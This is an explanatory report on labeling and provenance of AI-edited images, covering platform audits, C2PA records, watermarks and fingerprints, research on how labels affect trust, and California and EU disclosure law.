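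Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms in 2025. The platforms labeled only 169 of them (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them internally without showing them to users.

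Two more audits followed in 2026. Indicator posted more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 files with ten tools and uploaded them on September 21, for 59 uploads in all.

| Platform | Labeled in Indicator's audit, March 2026 | Labeled in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
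| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

Instagram may have improved between March and September, but the two tests used different tools and numbers of files, so the jump from 14% to 82% is a poor measure of progress. AI companies also mark their pictures in different ways, which makes the pictures harder to recognize. IPTC explained that Instagram recognized some pictures from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed because those sites weren't checking for the kind of mark Meta uses. Platforms labeled real posts less reliably than test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for posts using keywords such as "war" and "flood" and identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform's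 AI label.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their files again, most of the original signals were gone. This result is more important for someone who needs a photograph as evidence. It means a site can read a record, show a short label and discard the list of edits behind it. The signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read survived, which fits the claim that watermarks such as SynthID last longer than attached data.

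Photographs with an intact record are still rare online. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) sampled from the web in 2026 had one. The sample can't show how many of the others had lost a record and how many never had one. An insurer that refused pictures without a record would refuse nearly all of them.

### Finding a lost record again

One remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online database and link the picture to it. In a January 2025 information sheet, the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts describe this approach as "durable" credentials, which add a watermark and a fingerprint to the signed record. The watermark only has to hold an identifier. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues for using both a manifest and a watermark, because a manifest can describe an edit precisely but is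 easily lost, while a watermark holds less information but may survive long enough to lead back to the manifest. Nikon announced a watermark with the news agency AFP in January 2024 for the same purpose, but had given no timetable for it by the time of the Z6 III fault.

Software can compute a fingerprint from the picture itself, without hiding anything in it. In a simple version, the software divides the street photograph into an 8-by-8 grid and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. Two unrelated pictures will differ in about 32 of the 64 digits, but a recompressed copy might differ from the original in only one or two. A database that accepts up to eight differences will therefore match the copy to the original and return the stored record.

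Now suppose the owner has removed the no-parking sign. In a photograph of 1024 by 1024 pixels, each grid square measures 128 by 128 pixels, so a sign of 60 by 100 pixels touches at most four squares. The edited picture still matches, and the database returns the record of the original. If the record includes a thumbnail, the driver can see the sign in it. If the record shows only that a camera took the picture, the edited copy appears unedited. The exact hash can't show whether the picture was edited, because it also fails to match when a copy has only been recompressed.

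A forger can also exploit this. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns of pictures crafted to match another picture's fingerprint or watermark and so inherit its record. People should therefore treat a recovered record as a lead to an earlier picture, and compare that picture with the one in question.

Microsoft's report on media authentication also found that no single method is reliable and that relying too heavily on any of them could mislead the public, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026). Young and colleagues propose linking signed records with watermarks, and they want cameras and phones to do more of the work inside protected hardware. Watermarks also need detectors that outsiders can use. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six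 of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of the detectors.

### How labels change what people believe

Google marks ordinary photographs too because of the implied truth effect, which psychologists described in 2020 after studying fact-checking labels. People who saw warnings on some false stories became more likely to believe the stories without warnings, apparently because they assumed someone had checked them.

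In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan looked for the same effect with AI labels. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts each, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events shown had really happened. One group saw no labels. In two other groups, three of the AI images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". A label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average rating to about the 39th percentile. Unlabeled images gained about a fifth as much, enough to move an average rating to about the 52nd. The effect on any one unlabeled picture is slight, but most sites have far more unlabeled pictures than labeled ones.

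Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge the claims in 24 social media posts, which paired true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. Participants correctly judged slightly more of the false claims illustrated by AI images when those images had AI labels (84.9%, compared with 82.1% without labels). But people who saw labels were more likely than the control group to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though this result only just reached statistical significance.

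People in that experiment seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true. If insurers do the same, an owner who covers the no-parking sign with the Clone Stamp will benefit from having no AI label, while an honest tenant who used AI to brighten a dark photograph of a stain will come under suspicion.

Records can also raise trust. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) tested labels with 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Participants found news images with an origin label more credible and trusted the news source more. This is encouraging for honest newsrooms, but a false record like the pug's would presumably gain some of the same trust. People may also soon forget where an image came from. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870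 British adults saw a news article with either an agency photograph or an AI image, and many later remembered the picture's origin poorly.

### Labels on trivial edits

In 2024, Meta began putting the label "Made with AI" on pictures that carried an AI signal. Photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs after light retouching, and Meta replaced it with "AI info", which links to further details. The new label is a weaker claim but isn't more informative. The Decoder pointed out that viewers can't tell from it whether AI generated the whole picture, improved the sky or removed something small.

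None of these experiments isolated the effect of an AI label on trust in a trivially edited photograph. Feng and colleagues came closest, finding that edit histories made people trust composites less, which was usually right, but had mixed effects on other pictures. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those labeled "AI-assisted", so a label's wording matters, at least for messages. In a small study, *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), participants judged edits by their purpose and consequences. One participant who had wanted to exempt routine edits from labeling became less sure after discussing how people could misuse such edits.

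An indiscriminate label can also be abused. Young and colleagues describe reversal attacks, which make real pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look real. For example, someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a dented car could make a tiny edit to the sky with AI and circulate that version, which would carry the same label as a forgery.

The remedy is a label that describes the edit, such as "AI removed an object, lower right", so that an insurer could ignore an edit to the sky. The standard lets apps record where an edit was made, and apps that did so could use the location to word the label. Feng and colleagues found that people wanted something they could take in at a glance. That is an obstacle to detailed labels on social media, but less of one for an insurer or a lawyer, who has time to open the full record.

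### The risk to photographers

More detailed and durable records also make it easier to trace a photographer. Someone who photographs police violence may be in danger if the file shows where she stood, when she was there or which other pictures she took that day. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* treats the records as a new source of data for companies to store and use, including in databases outside the file.

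Recovering lost records increases this risk. A photographer can now protect herself by deleting the record from her file before she posts it. This no longer works if a watermark or fingerprint leads back to a stored copy of the record. Whoever runs the database may also learn which pictures people look up.

C2PA responds that its system is opt-in, that a record doesn't have to name anyone, and that its requirements include privacy and human rights. According to IPTC, creators can attach their identity through a separate specification. The Pixel's one-time keys prevent anyone from linking two photographs by their signatures. Microsoft has released a prototype that would hide the signer's identity while letting others check the signature.

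These measures help a photographer who controls her own equipment and knows what it records. Keeping a record is less voluntary if an insurer pays faster for photographs that have one, or if an editor won't accept pictures without one. Some of the privacy protections also weaken the evidence, because they make the revocation check optional and leave the GPS location unprotected. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that this trade-off is partly unnecessary. Revocation lists would keep a check private, and an additional signature could show that someone had deliberately removed a location while still exposing anyone who inserted a false one.

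## What California and the European Union require to be disclosed

Companies used to decide whether their editing tools would mark the pictures they changed. Since August 2, 2026, laws in California and the European Union have required many AI edits to be marked. California rewrote its law on September 30, which made much of the August press coverage out of date.

### California's first version and the rewrite

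The California AI Transparency Act began as Senate Bill 942, which the state enacted in 2024. It applied to companies whose generative AI had more than a million monthly users and was open to the public in California. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* reproduces the section on disclosure as it stood in early September 2026. It distinguished two kinds:

- A manifest disclosure is one that people can easily see, such as a label on the picture. Companies had to offer it to users as an option.
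- A latent disclosure is hidden in the file for software to read. Companies had to include it in every picture their AI created. It had to give the company's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time and date, and a unique identifier.

Companies also had to provide a free detection tool that anyone could use to check whether a picture came from their AI. In mid-August, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that such tools were missing.

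The first version left unclear whether edited photographs needed hidden data. The optional label covered pictures that a company's AI had "created or altered", but the compulsory hidden data covered only AI-generated content "created by" that AI. If the AI added a dent to a real photograph, the company could have argued that the picture was altered, not created, and left out the hidden data. That argument might have failed, because the same section required the time of the picture's "creation or alteration".

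Senate Bill 1000 extended the hidden-data requirement to altered pictures, as far as that is technically feasible, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary. The data must now state whether the AI created the picture or altered it. The bill also removed the threshold of a million users, so the maker of a small editing app has the same duties as Google. Companies no longer have to offer a visible label, and they can rely on another company's checking tool. The bill exempts "minor modifications", such as cropping, resizing and changes to color.

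### Platforms from 2027, cameras from 2028

A second law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), delayed the start of the first from January to August 2026 and added duties for other businesses. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must check the files they distribute for provenance data, show users that it exists, and let them inspect it. Where technically feasible, they must also not knowingly remove it. The data must follow a widely adopted standard, and Content Credentials is the obvious candidate.

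The platform rules cover social media, file-sharing services, search engines and messaging services with more than two million monthly users, but a messaging service counts only if people can send something to more than 100 others at once. An insurer's claims website doesn't distribute pictures to other users, so it isn't a platform and could go on stripping records from the photographs that customers upload.

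From January 1, 2028, California will require makers of cameras and phones to embed hidden data by default but let users choose whether to include it. The data must include the manufacturer, the model, and the time and date. The rule applies only to devices first produced for sale in California on or after that day.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that committed one violation a day for a year would owe about $1.8 million. Only the state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for these penalties, so the driver in the parking dispute could not.

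### What Article 50 requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires "providers", the companies that make AI systems, to mark AI-generated or AI-altered pictures in a form that software can read and to provide a way to detect them. The article also covers "deployers", the people and organizations, including public authorities, that use AI professionally. If they use it to make a deepfake, they must disclose this in a way that people can notice without special tools.

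The Digital Omnibus, an amendment adopted this summer, extended the deadline to start marking to December 2, 2026, for toolmakers whose systems were already on the market before August 2. The extension, which has now run out, covered most of the editing tools described so far. The amendment did not delay the duty to disclose deepfakes, which has applied since August 2.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 20, 2026) interpret the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Under the guidelines, a realistic picture of a person, famous or not, or of an object or a place can count as a deepfake if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

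Toolmakers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The Commission published the final version on June 10, and about 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), toolmakers who sign must mark pictures with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and offer a free detector. Their detectors must work together by February 2, 2027. Deployers who sign must put an "AI" icon or an equivalent label on a deepfake.

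EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than California's daily penalties are likely to total. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities.

Article 50 has no equivalent of California's rule for platforms. The Commission "strongly encourages" sites to preserve marks, but the article places no duty on a site that only passes on other people's pictures. This is a serious weakness, because in a September test of social media sites, most of the original signals were missing from files after upload and download. The EU's Digital Services Act does require the largest platforms to deal with risks such as disinformation, and it lists labels on deceptive pictures as one possible measure. That measure covers pictures made with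 any tool, including the Clone Stamp.

### Four edits under both laws

| Edit | California: toolmaker | EU: toolmaker | EU: user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph made brighter | No mark | No mark, unless the change is extreme and alters the meaning | Nothing |
| A tourist removed from a holiday photo | Hidden mark | Mark if the removal changes the meaning | Nothing |
| A dent added to a car for a claim | Hidden mark | Mark | Visible label if the user acts professionally |
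| Tears added to an arrested person's face | Hidden mark | Mark | Visible label if the user is an authority, a business or a news outlet |

California's act puts no duty on the person who edits a picture. If an edited picture appears on a large platform after January 1, the platform will have to show any standard provenance record still in the file.

A tenant might use AI to brighten a dark photograph of a stain. A June draft of SB 1000 exempted changes to brightness, contrast and color as minor modifications, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1000* (2026). The exemption probably survived in the final law. The European guidelines also treat lightening and darkening as standard editing, but they require a mark if an extreme change alters what the picture means, a limit the California draft did not include. If a landlord darkened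 the photograph until the stain disappeared, the file would need a mark in the EU.

Removing a tourist from a photo isn't on California's list of edits that need no mark, so the toolmaker has to mark the result. The European Union's guidelines are less clear. An earlier draft, as summarized by the law firm Covington, treated object removal as a substantive change that needed marking. Under the final text, removal needs a mark only when it "changes meaning and substance of the content". A separate passage gives "removing passerby" as an example of an edit that may be too minor to create a deepfake.

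That test is sensible for a human reader, but the toolmaker has to apply it through software. An app that erases a man from a street can't determine whether he was a stranger in the background or the only witness to a crash, and the user may not know at the time either. A cautious company would mark every removal, while one that wanted to avoid labels on holiday pictures could cite the Commission's example and leave small removals unmarked.

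Both laws require the toolmaker to mark the photograph with the added dent, but they differ on what the person who added it must do. Under Article 50, a car owner who files one claim for a private car is probably acting in a personal capacity and so doesn't have to label the image. The exemption doesn't cover activities that someone regularly earns money from, so a host who rents out a flat in Paris and adds a crack to a photograph of its coffee table would have to disclose the edit to whoever judges the claim. No forger will do that, but the rule could still add a fine for a dishonest business, and it gives an honest one a reason to label a picture it has altered for illustration.

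The picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong weeping shows the largest difference between the laws. In California, the maker of the editing tool would have to hide a mark in the file, but the White House would not have to tell anyone that it had been altered. In the EU, a public authority that published such a picture would have to label it visibly.

The White House's defense that the picture was a meme would not remove that duty. Evidently satirical works need only a less intrusive disclosure, but the Commission excludes ambiguous pictures from this lighter rule. The stricter rule also applies when a picture both informs and entertains, and a post announcing an arrest does inform. Deployers must also consider viewers who are easily misled, including children and older people. One defender of the picture said that grandparents might not recognize it as a meme, which weakens the meme defense under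 the European test.

The label would not have been required for this picture, because the White House posted it in January and the duty does not apply to pictures posted before August 2. For later pictures, the guidelines extend the duty to organizations outside the EU that post deepfakes on the open internet, though it is unclear whether a European regulator would try to fine the US government.

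### Sharpening and resizing

Some of the exceptions cover a kind of edit that has already introduced false detail. The guidelines list sharpening "for enhanced clarity" as standard editing, and California's June draft listed sharpening as a minor modification. When Auckland police used a generative tool to sharpen an image of a stolen guitar, it added a false brand name. The exceptions are based on the kind of edit, even though this error came from how the tool carried it out.

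The guidelines also exempt "pixel filling for aspect ratio adaptation", which covers outpainting a picture to fit a different frame. Outpainting of this kind probably turned Georgie Purcell's dress into a crop top in Nine's picture. A regulator could still object to a picture like that, because the guidelines require a mark for changes to a person's body shape and define standard editing as work that doesn't generate new content. But a company that relied on the list of examples might not have marked it.

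Exempting these edits by name makes sense for ordinary filters. A better rule for generative tools would require a mark whenever the software invents detail, whatever the edit is called. The toolmaker knows when that happens, even if it can't judge whether the edit changes the picture's meaning. But many harmless pictures would then be marked, and photographers complained about this when Meta labeled light retouching.

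Professionals also find it hard to tell which edits are exempt. The law firm Orrick lists blurring a face among the edits that are not exempt, although the guidelines exempt it.

### An edit history or a sign that AI was used

Neither law requires a full edit history. The European Commission says that toolmakers need not "record or keep a full provenance chain". The code of practice only encourages signatories to add richer provenance data and a second layer behind the icon that distinguishes generated pictures from modified ones.

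California requires slightly more detail about each AI edit. Suppose the owner of the hatchback erases the no-parking sign with a tool that discloses only what the law requires. Her insurer could learn the name and version of the system that altered the photograph, the time of the edit (18:35), and an identifier for the picture. The data would not show that she had removed an object, where it had been, or whether she had also cropped the photograph, but it could still give the driver grounds to ask for the original.

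California doesn't require anyone to record a picture's editing history, although *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California* (Hernandez, 2026) described the Californian and European standards as giving users a history of how content may have changed over time. The closest requirement in the Californian text is that platforms provide information about a picture's "authenticity, origin, or history of modification". Because of the "or", a platform may not need to show a history even where a full one exists, but it must let users inspect all the available data that can't identify a person. The law therefore protects a history that a phone or an app has recorded voluntarily, at least on large platforms.

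### Prohibition and fraud law

Some edited pictures are unacceptable even when people know they are edited, contrary to the assumption behind disclosure rules. "Nudification" apps, for example, turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude, usually of a woman or girl who has not agreed to it. This can be done with ordinary inpainting, with the mask over the clothes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a count of more than 200 million visits to nudification sites in the first half of 2024, and a case in which nude deepfakes of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school.

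Such an app could comply with Article 50 by marking its output, but that would not help the girl in the picture. The EU has therefore banned these apps. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Digital Omnibus that extended the deadline for marking also introduced this ban, which covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material as well, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

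Lawmakers can ban nudification apps because they have hardly any legitimate use. A ban would not work against a tool that adds dents to photos of cars, because a body shop might use it to show a customer what a repair will fix, and a film crew might use it to avoid damaging a real car. Adding a dent is wrongful when someone claims the damage is real.

Fraud law covers that claim. California's Penal Code, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly present a false insurance claim, whether the claimant faked the damage with generative AI or the Clone Stamp, or caused it deliberately. It therefore applies to edits that both disclosure laws miss. But a prosecutor has to prove that the claimant knew the claim was false. A hidden mark that records the time of the edit could help, since a dent that software added two hours before the claim is hard to explain as a mistake.

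A label also doesn't make a false claim honest. If the owner invents a dent and tells her insurer that the "AI" label is there because she brightened the picture, she is lying even though the label is accurate. Similarly, under the guidelines, labeling a deepfake doesn't affect whether it is illegal under other laws.

### Objections and replies

TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, two groups that represent technology companies, opposed AB 853, arguing that provenance records and watermarks are too immature for prescriptive regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 853*. The failures of Nikon's camera and of several checking tools support the claim that the technology is immature. So does the legislature's own finding in SB 1000 that "AI provenance technology is still developing", quoted by TechInformed,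 a technology news site. But that immaturity doesn't clearly rule out regulation, because both laws require only what is technically feasible, and a record in the file can be required even if it is imperfect.

TechNet later gave SB 1000 conditional support but complained that the bill would make model developers police the companies that license their systems. The enacted version addresses much of this complaint by not requiring developers to monitor licensees. They must act only when they know that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules.

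Free software is harder to regulate. Article 50 applies to open-source systems, and from January AB 853 will forbid websites from knowingly offering AI systems that add no disclosure. But copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers can still edit photographs without marking them.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a civil society group, objected to losing the visible label, which it called the most accessible way for people to tell where a picture came from. Josh Becker, the senator behind the bill, replied that visible labels imply that every unlabeled picture is authentic. Experiments have found this effect, but it was small for any one picture. A better reason to accept the label's loss, at least for photographs used as evidence, is that users could choose whether to add it, and a forger would have left it off.

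CITED had a stronger objection to the list of minor modifications, which includes cropping. The owner of the hatchback could crop out a no-parking sign at the edge of her photograph instead of erasing it. Cropping would add no invented detail, but the picture would be just as misleading about where she had parked. An edit history that recorded the crop would give the driver a reason to ask for the full frame.

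In *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law*, Consumer Reports welcomed AB 853 because platforms would make clear when content is "AI-generated, altered, or authentic". Platforms can do this only if the file still contains a provenance record and the record is true. The committee's analysis of SB 1000 warns of a reversal attack, in which someone adds an AI watermark to a genuine picture to discredit it. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Legislative Scoring Report* (2025) recommended that California check whether provenance data is accurate and set penalties for false or misleading disclosures. The published summaries of SB 1000 mention a penalty for companies that falsely claim an exemption for assistive technology, but none for a person who marks a real photograph as fake.
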